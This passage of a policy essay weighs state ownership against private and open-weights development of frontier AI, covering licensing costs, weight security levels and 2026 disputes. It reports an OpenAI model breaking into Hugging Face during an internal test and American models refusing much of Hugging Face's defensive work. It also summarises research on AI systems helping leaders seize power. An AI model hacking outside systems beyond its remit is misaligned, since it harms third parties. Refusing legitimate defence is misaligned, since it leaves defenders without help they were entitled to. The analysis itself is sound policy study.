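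Delay also costs developers money. Ball wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that frontier developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. As an illustration, suppose a model cost $1.2 billion and earns $10 million a day for 120 days, until a rival's model takes its customers. If the government holds the model back for 30 days and the rival arrives on schedule, the developer loses a quarter of its selling time and $300 million in earnings.

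The loss would be larger if sales were highest at launch. It would be smaller if the government delayed the rival too, and it might disappear if the official tests ran alongside checks the company was doing anyway. Ball adds that investors are paying for data centres because they expect customers all over the world, and that nobody will spend $100 billion to serve 100 approved companies. These arguments count against slow licensing of private firms, but they have little bearing on state ownership, because Congress could fund a government laboratory that never had to recover its costs.

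### Companies are unelected too

Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Framed that way, the answer has to be elected leaders, and Ball's concession about the contract partly supports it. But Gruber (2026) noticed that Congress was absent from the dispute. Americans had elected the president, but their representatives had never voted on whether the government could use AI to turn purchased data into a file on every citizen. Permitting "all lawful use" sounds like deference to the law, but the law had not kept up with the technology.

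Thompson sympathises with Luckey, but his own argument is harsher. Amodei had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson says, then Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military, and no state will tolerate that. In his view, either the company accepts a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei. Anton Leicht argues similarly in *Locked Down* that nation states kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing tanks, missiles and supercomputers as they appeared.

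This is a plausible prediction but a poor justification, because "might makes right" would excuse seizing any company that officials feared. It is still a difficulty for Ball, because he expects AI to be more powerful than most people expect, and the more powerful it is, the less likely a state is to leave it in private hands.

Ball's answer is to spread AI so widely that confiscating it would hurt too many people. He admits that the government could use the Defense Production Act to commandeer the companies' computers, but he doubts it will, because the state needs the labs and every bank, university and industry would have a stake in keeping them open. This idea was partly tested in June, when the government withdrew Fable only a few days after users got it, then restored it in under three weeks. The reversal is some sign of the pressure Ball has in mind, but a model that hospitals and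 banks had relied on for years would be a better test.

Research on coups gives reasons to distrust both governments and AI companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI able to replace those people removes this need. A head of state could staff the government and army with AI systems that obey only him. A company's leaders could secretly train a model to serve them and then sell it to the military. The danger grows if a small group has exclusive access to the strongest models. This supports Ball's opposition to a state monopoly, but it weakens his case for trusting companies more, since a lab that can build an army's AI could seize power without first having a monopoly on violence.

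In 2025, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Ball about the possibility of a coup by an AI system that ran most of the military. Ball did not take the danger very seriously. He answered that the Pentagon could barely adopt the AI it had, and he doubted that any leader in a democracy would have a reason to hand over so much control. Wiblin replied that a leader who wanted to stay in power would have an excellent reason. Ball's later writing about the executive branch makes Wiblin's reply look stronger.

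The government owned none of the companies involved in the events of 2026, so those events are indirect evidence about state ownership. They do show that officials with vague powers used them abruptly, changed their explanations and may have let a political grudge affect their judgement. The same officials would presumably have run a state laboratory. A more independent body would be hard to create, because the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter at the end of June that the president can fire the heads of almost any federal agency at will. Mowshowitz quotes Ben Rossen's warning that the ruling would cover a commission with power to license AI models. It might also cover the commission that would vote the public's shares under Bernie Sanders's proposal.

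Private ownership did not protect Anthropic from losing a contract, its reputation with military customers and nearly three weeks of sales of its best model. But the company kept the right to refuse the Pentagon's terms, to sell to other customers and to sue. The director of a state laboratory who refused to help with surveillance would have lost the job. These rights seem a real advantage of private ownership, though their value depends on how the courts rule.

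### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball does want frontier AI regulated. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that laws should apply to large AI developers as organisations, rather than to particular models or uses. One advantage of this approach, which has become clearer since, is that it can cover models before they are released. Ball expects companies to make their most important decisions about models they use internally, for example to speed up their own research. A rule that applies only on release would come too late for those decisions.

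Ball's June 2026 proposal, which Mowshowitz summarises, starts from existing state laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar transparency requirements for frontier developers, and Illinois also requires audits. Companies already publish safety frameworks, in which they describe the dangers they test for and how they will respond if they find them. Private auditors would check whether a company follows its framework, and the government would supervise the auditors. Elected politicians would decide how safe is safe enough, and technical bodies would work out how to measure safety. The security agencies could still run their own tests. Ball says a draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, comes very close to his proposal.

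Such auditors might have helped in June by telling the government whether the jailbreak was serious, since every model has jailbreaks. But auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees may hesitate to fail them, so much would depend on how strictly the government supervised the auditors. Mowshowitz thinks the plan is a reasonable start and "the least you can do". The plan also wouldn't limit the president's other powers. Even if an auditor had certified Fable in May, the Commerce Department could still have used export controls to take it offline in June.

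## The open-weights and accelerationist case against guarding AI in secret

In March 2024 Marc Andreessen wrote on X, without meaning it, that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized". He was quarrelling with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended the company for publishing less and less of its research. Andreessen supposed, for the sake of argument, that AI was like atomic technology in 1943. American AI labs should then look like Los Alamos, where the United States designed the bomb, with armed guards, lie-detector tests and sealed rooms for secret work. He wrote that they were instead the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese", so the government would have to take over. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* (Hetzner, 2024) reported his clarification that he did not want the government to intervene.

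Andreessen's argument is a reductio ad absurdum. He rejects the comparison with the bomb because it leads to nationalisation, which he finds unacceptable. This only persuades people who also find nationalisation unacceptable. Three months later Leopold Aschenbrenner made the same comparison, asked for much the same precautions and accepted a government project. The argument also overlooks that a technology can need vetted staff and sealed rooms without needing a public owner. Lockheed Martin, for example, builds secret aircraft in its own guarded plants.

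Andreessen does seem to have meant the part about weak security. In a talk earlier that year, transcribed in a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), he said that stealing a software company's code takes only a cleaner with a USB stick at three in the morning. His remedy was to publish the code. Hidden code keeps its flaws, and a thief can find them all. Programmers who publish their code have to make it secure even against attackers who have read it, and many more people look for mistakes.

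That is good advice for software, but it applies poorly to model weights. A bank can publish its encryption program because the keys stay private. With a frontier model, people fear that the wrong person will run it, and a published model runs equally well for everyone. Also, no one can find a model's flaws by reading its billions of weights, though outside researchers can learn a lot by experimenting with them.

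### What it would take to stop a foreign state

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government to work out what guarding weights properly would involve. Its report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the added measures |
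|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, disloyal employees | Restricted software for reaching the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
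| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolation from all other networks, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Limiting outgoing data makes weights easier to guard than most secrets because the files are so large. Suppose a model fills 2 terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who got inside would need 200 days to copy it, leaving plenty of time for the guards to notice. But some of the experts thought such limits would not work and would badly hamper legitimate use. They disagreed even more about the top security levels. A few believed SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others believed nothing could seriously hinder a top state. Research ideas are harder to protect because employees can carry them out in their heads, although a later RAND report on these "algorithmic insights" describes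 the problem as manageable.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. Such help falls well short of government hosting.

The companies started far from that standard. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that none of them met SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimated that most were at SL2 or SL3 and that SL5 could take five years of research. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, one of the security tiers in its own safety policy, promised protection from criminal gangs, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks. It excluded sophisticated insiders and employees recruited by a state, according to the text quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. No leading lab appears to have claimed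 SL5 in 2026. People were still writing the first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and IFP, a Washington think tank, published a proposal for a national sprint to reach SL5.

Moving model weights to a government site may not keep them secure, because government sites leak too. The NSA and the CIA have both lost collections of their own hacking tools. In 2017 attackers used one of the NSA's tools in WannaCry, malicious software that hit 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Those tools were small files, though, and terabytes of weights would be harder to steal.

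SL5 also conflicts with letting people use the model. RAND exempts models that are serving customers from its isolation rule and says that protecting them to the same standard needs more research. A government laboratory that served no customers could isolate its weights completely, which would give it the exclusive control that advocates of open weights fear most.

### The argument from unequal access

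Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote the fullest early statement of that fear in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. He began with the difference between having a model and using a service. A ChatGPT customer sends text and gets text back within the limits OpenAI sets, while someone with the weights can retrain the model, study its workings and remove the limits.

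Howard argued that if AI becomes very powerful, nobody who wants money or power will settle for the restricted version. Some people will bribe or blackmail an employee for a copy. Large companies and governments will train their own, which he thought would cost about $100 million. Others will work their way into senior jobs at the labs or the agencies that supervise them. A board that decides who may build such models could become the most powerful group in the world. Howard had private labs in mind, but the danger seems greater with a single state project, since ambitious people would have only one institution to capture.

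Howard can argue that secrecy risks both leaks and monopoly, even though easy leaks would seem to prevent a lasting monopoly, because theft spreads a model unevenly. A spy agency that steals a model will not share it with hospitals or with the volunteers who maintain public software, so the public can remain shut out even after a rival state has the model. SL5 security would remove theft as a reason to publish, but it would make the worry about monopoly worse.

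Mark Zuckerberg applied the same reasoning to China in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published in July 2024 with Meta's Llama 3.1, then one of the best open models. He thought China would steal closed models anyway, so closing them would mainly hurt American startups and universities. He also expected large institutions to hold off small attackers who had the same models, because the institutions could run them on far more computers. He openly said Meta wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's AI as it had depended on Apple's phones.

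Meta's interest has since changed. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026 the company released a new model, Muse Spark, without its weights.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more concerned with what happens after a dangerous ability spreads. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they object to "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, because it is brittle, since a single leak ends any safety that depends on nobody else having the model. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening whatever an attacker would target. A request for a model to write a polite email about an invoice doesn't show whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email filter can detect that the link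 leads to a fake bank.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect society to have time to adapt, because people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Their argument is much less reassuring about crime, because an extortionist can try a new model the day it appears and tolerate nine failures out of ten.

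### Accelerationists and Vitalik Buterin

Effective accelerationists base their broader objection to central control on physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which two pseudonymous authors posted in July 2022, argues that matter with a supply of energy tends to arrange itself to capture and use more energy. In this account, life, intelligence and markets continue the tendency, and a civilisation should go along with it by growing. It holds that growth needs variety, because evolution and markets can only select among things that somebody has tried, and that a central authority reduces this variety.

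One of the two authors, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded a chip company. He made a more political case to the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023, saying he feared that governments and a few companies would use alarm about AI to keep the best systems for themselves and leave individuals with much weaker ones. He expected competition to keep AI reliable, since customers abandon products that fail them.

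The political case is better without the physics. An outcome isn't good just because matter tends towards it, and the *Notes* profess no special loyalty to biological life, which will put off most people who want AI to go well for humans. Speed is also a poor reason to oppose a state project. Aschenbrenner's project would spend trillions of dollars to go faster, and somebody who cared only about acceleration might well support it, so Verdon's real objection has to be to the concentration of power.

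Openness may even slow AI development. In July 2026 Dean Ball argued that releases of open weights are inherently "decelerationist", according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. This is probably because free models take customers from the companies that pay for the most advanced research. Accelerationists who also want open weights may have to choose between openness and faster progress.

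Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares the fear of monopoly but doesn't trust acceleration. In *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at around 10 percent. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, air filtering and provably secure software, so that people can protect themselves without a powerful guardian.

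Buterin also reported nine Twitter polls in which he asked people to choose between delaying advanced AI by ten years for everyone and giving one named group, such as a company, a government or an international body, a monopoly on it. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. The polls are weak evidence of public opinion, though their consistency is interesting. Buterin's followers chose whether to answer, and many of them probably came from cryptocurrency, where distrust of central authority is common. They also could not vote for open development or for several regulated competitors. The results are also awkward for Verdon, since these voters disliked monopoly enough to accept the long delay that his movement exists to prevent.

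Buterin opposes a monopoly on AI but is open to very strong public powers over it. In January 2025 he said that if legal liability proved too weak, he would consider hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

### Attack and defence in July 2026

An attack on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, tested the claim that wide access helps defenders. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its own models had broken into the site during an internal test. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* called this the first reported case of its kind. Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable for its defence, but they "refused a large part of that work" (Fortune, 2026). The team then switched to an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese company. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted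 to a Chinese AI model*, attributed the refusals to the American models' safety guardrails.

Such refusals are hard to avoid, because a defender studying an attack asks about malicious code and stolen passwords, just as an attacker would. American labs offer their strongest hacking models to a few hundred approved organisations, but ORF Middle East points out that nobody can list the next victim in advance. A fast way for victims to prove their identity might have worked as well as open weights. But Hugging Face could run the Z.ai model without anyone's permission, which matters during an attack.

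The break-in counts against another of Howard's claims. He wanted to regulate the use of models but not their development, arguing that a model harms nobody until someone uses it. But an OpenAI model that had not yet been released harmed an outside company. Howard could count an internal test as use, but then regulating use would mean regulating much of what happens inside a lab.

Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and others signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models create single points of failure. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, including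 Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models, signed over the first weekend and that Anthropic did not sign.

Self-interest influences this whole debate. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that such interests on every side had kept the debate shallow.

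In Anthropic's statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with ordinary materials, whereas making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The biological example is the best objection to Howard, because immunity can't be spread around the world in a day as a software patch can.

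### Why nobody can take a model back

A company that runs its own model can watch for abuse, close an account and repair a safeguard overnight. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes people misusing its closed models between December 2025 and August 2026. Closed models are therefore no guarantee of safety, but Anthropic could at least see some of the misuse. A developer that has published a model's weights can't see what people do with their own copies. Users can train the refusals out of those copies fairly cheaply, and releasing a corrected version does not replace the copies people already have. The July letter conceded that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

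Advocates reply that the right measure is the added risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked how much an open model helps an attacker who already has search engines, textbooks and closed models. If a model only repeats what is in a library, suppressing it achieves little. They found that most studies of misuse had not compared open models with these existing resources.

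Asking how much a model adds to what is already available is the right way to judge a single release, but it can mislead over a series. Each new open model may pass because it adds only a little to the one before, while ten of them together add a great deal. A Chinese release also makes the next American one look harmless, because the dangerous ability is already public.

Hacking may soon make the added risk large. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network was hardened, but nobody was defending it, safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into.

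Ball's view of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives a rough idea of when such an ability might be free to download. In a July 2026 post reproduced by bubbles.town, he judged it about as good at programming as the best public models of the first quarter, a lag of roughly four to six months. If the same lag held for hacking, an open model could match the December result by late spring 2027. One person's impression of one model is weak evidence for a forecast, and restrictions on chips could lengthen the lag. Defenders could spend the $168 first and fix what they found, but many small organisations would not, and they could not count on a lab to block the attacker's account.

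### Who would pay for open models

Howard suggested that volunteers could train powerful models together on the graphics cards in their gaming computers. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who supports a joint project between the United States and its allies, thinks such efforts are hopeless at the frontier. Belfield estimated that training GPT-4 took 2×10^25 operations and thought that a run 10,000 times larger was possible by 2030. Such a run would require hundreds of billions of dollars, which no university, startup or open-source group could raise.

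Some arithmetic supports Belfield's argument. If a gaming card does 20 trillion useful operations a second and runs continuously for 100 days, about 120,000 cards could match GPT-4's training. A popular cause could perhaps gather that many. The 2030 run would need about 1.2 billion cards, even if home internet connections caused no delay. Belfield accepts that better algorithms or better ways of training across many sites would weaken his argument, but the improvements would have to be very large.

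An open frontier model therefore has to come from a rich company or a state willing to give it away, and Chinese companies now lead in doing so. That helps users everywhere. But it is an uncomfortable result for Americans who hoped that openness would protect them from dependence on a few powerful institutions, because Moonshot or Z.ai could stop publishing whenever they liked. Ball had expected DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, to stop releasing its best model openly by the end of March 2026. He was wrong, but in June he still expected it to happen eventually.

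Ball calls himself a "spiritual supporter" of open source. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it suits shared public systems, such as an AI that settles disputes, because all the parties could inspect it. He also favours open models for robots, because a lawnmower company, for example, will never train its own model, and he sees little national security risk in a lawnmower that runs an open one. He finds the economics and security problems of opening the most capable digital models "pretty rough". His plan to deter nationalisation by spreading AI widely does not depend on open weights, because closed services can reach as many users if the government lets companies sell them. The June export controls showed that the government can stop those sales quickly.

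By July he had become harsher and had started working at OpenAI, which loses sales to free models. He wrote that a world dominated by open weights would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. If anyone can copy a model for free, its developer cannot recover the cost of training it, private investors leave, and only governments can pay for the next one. Linux, the free operating system, is a partial counterexample because competing companies jointly pay for its upkeep, but it never needed billions of dollars up front for each new version.

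If Ball is right, open weights could lead back to the state funding that many of their supporters wanted to avoid. Even then, a government that paid for a model and published its weights could influence the model's answers, but it could not choose who used the model or stop anyone from changing it.
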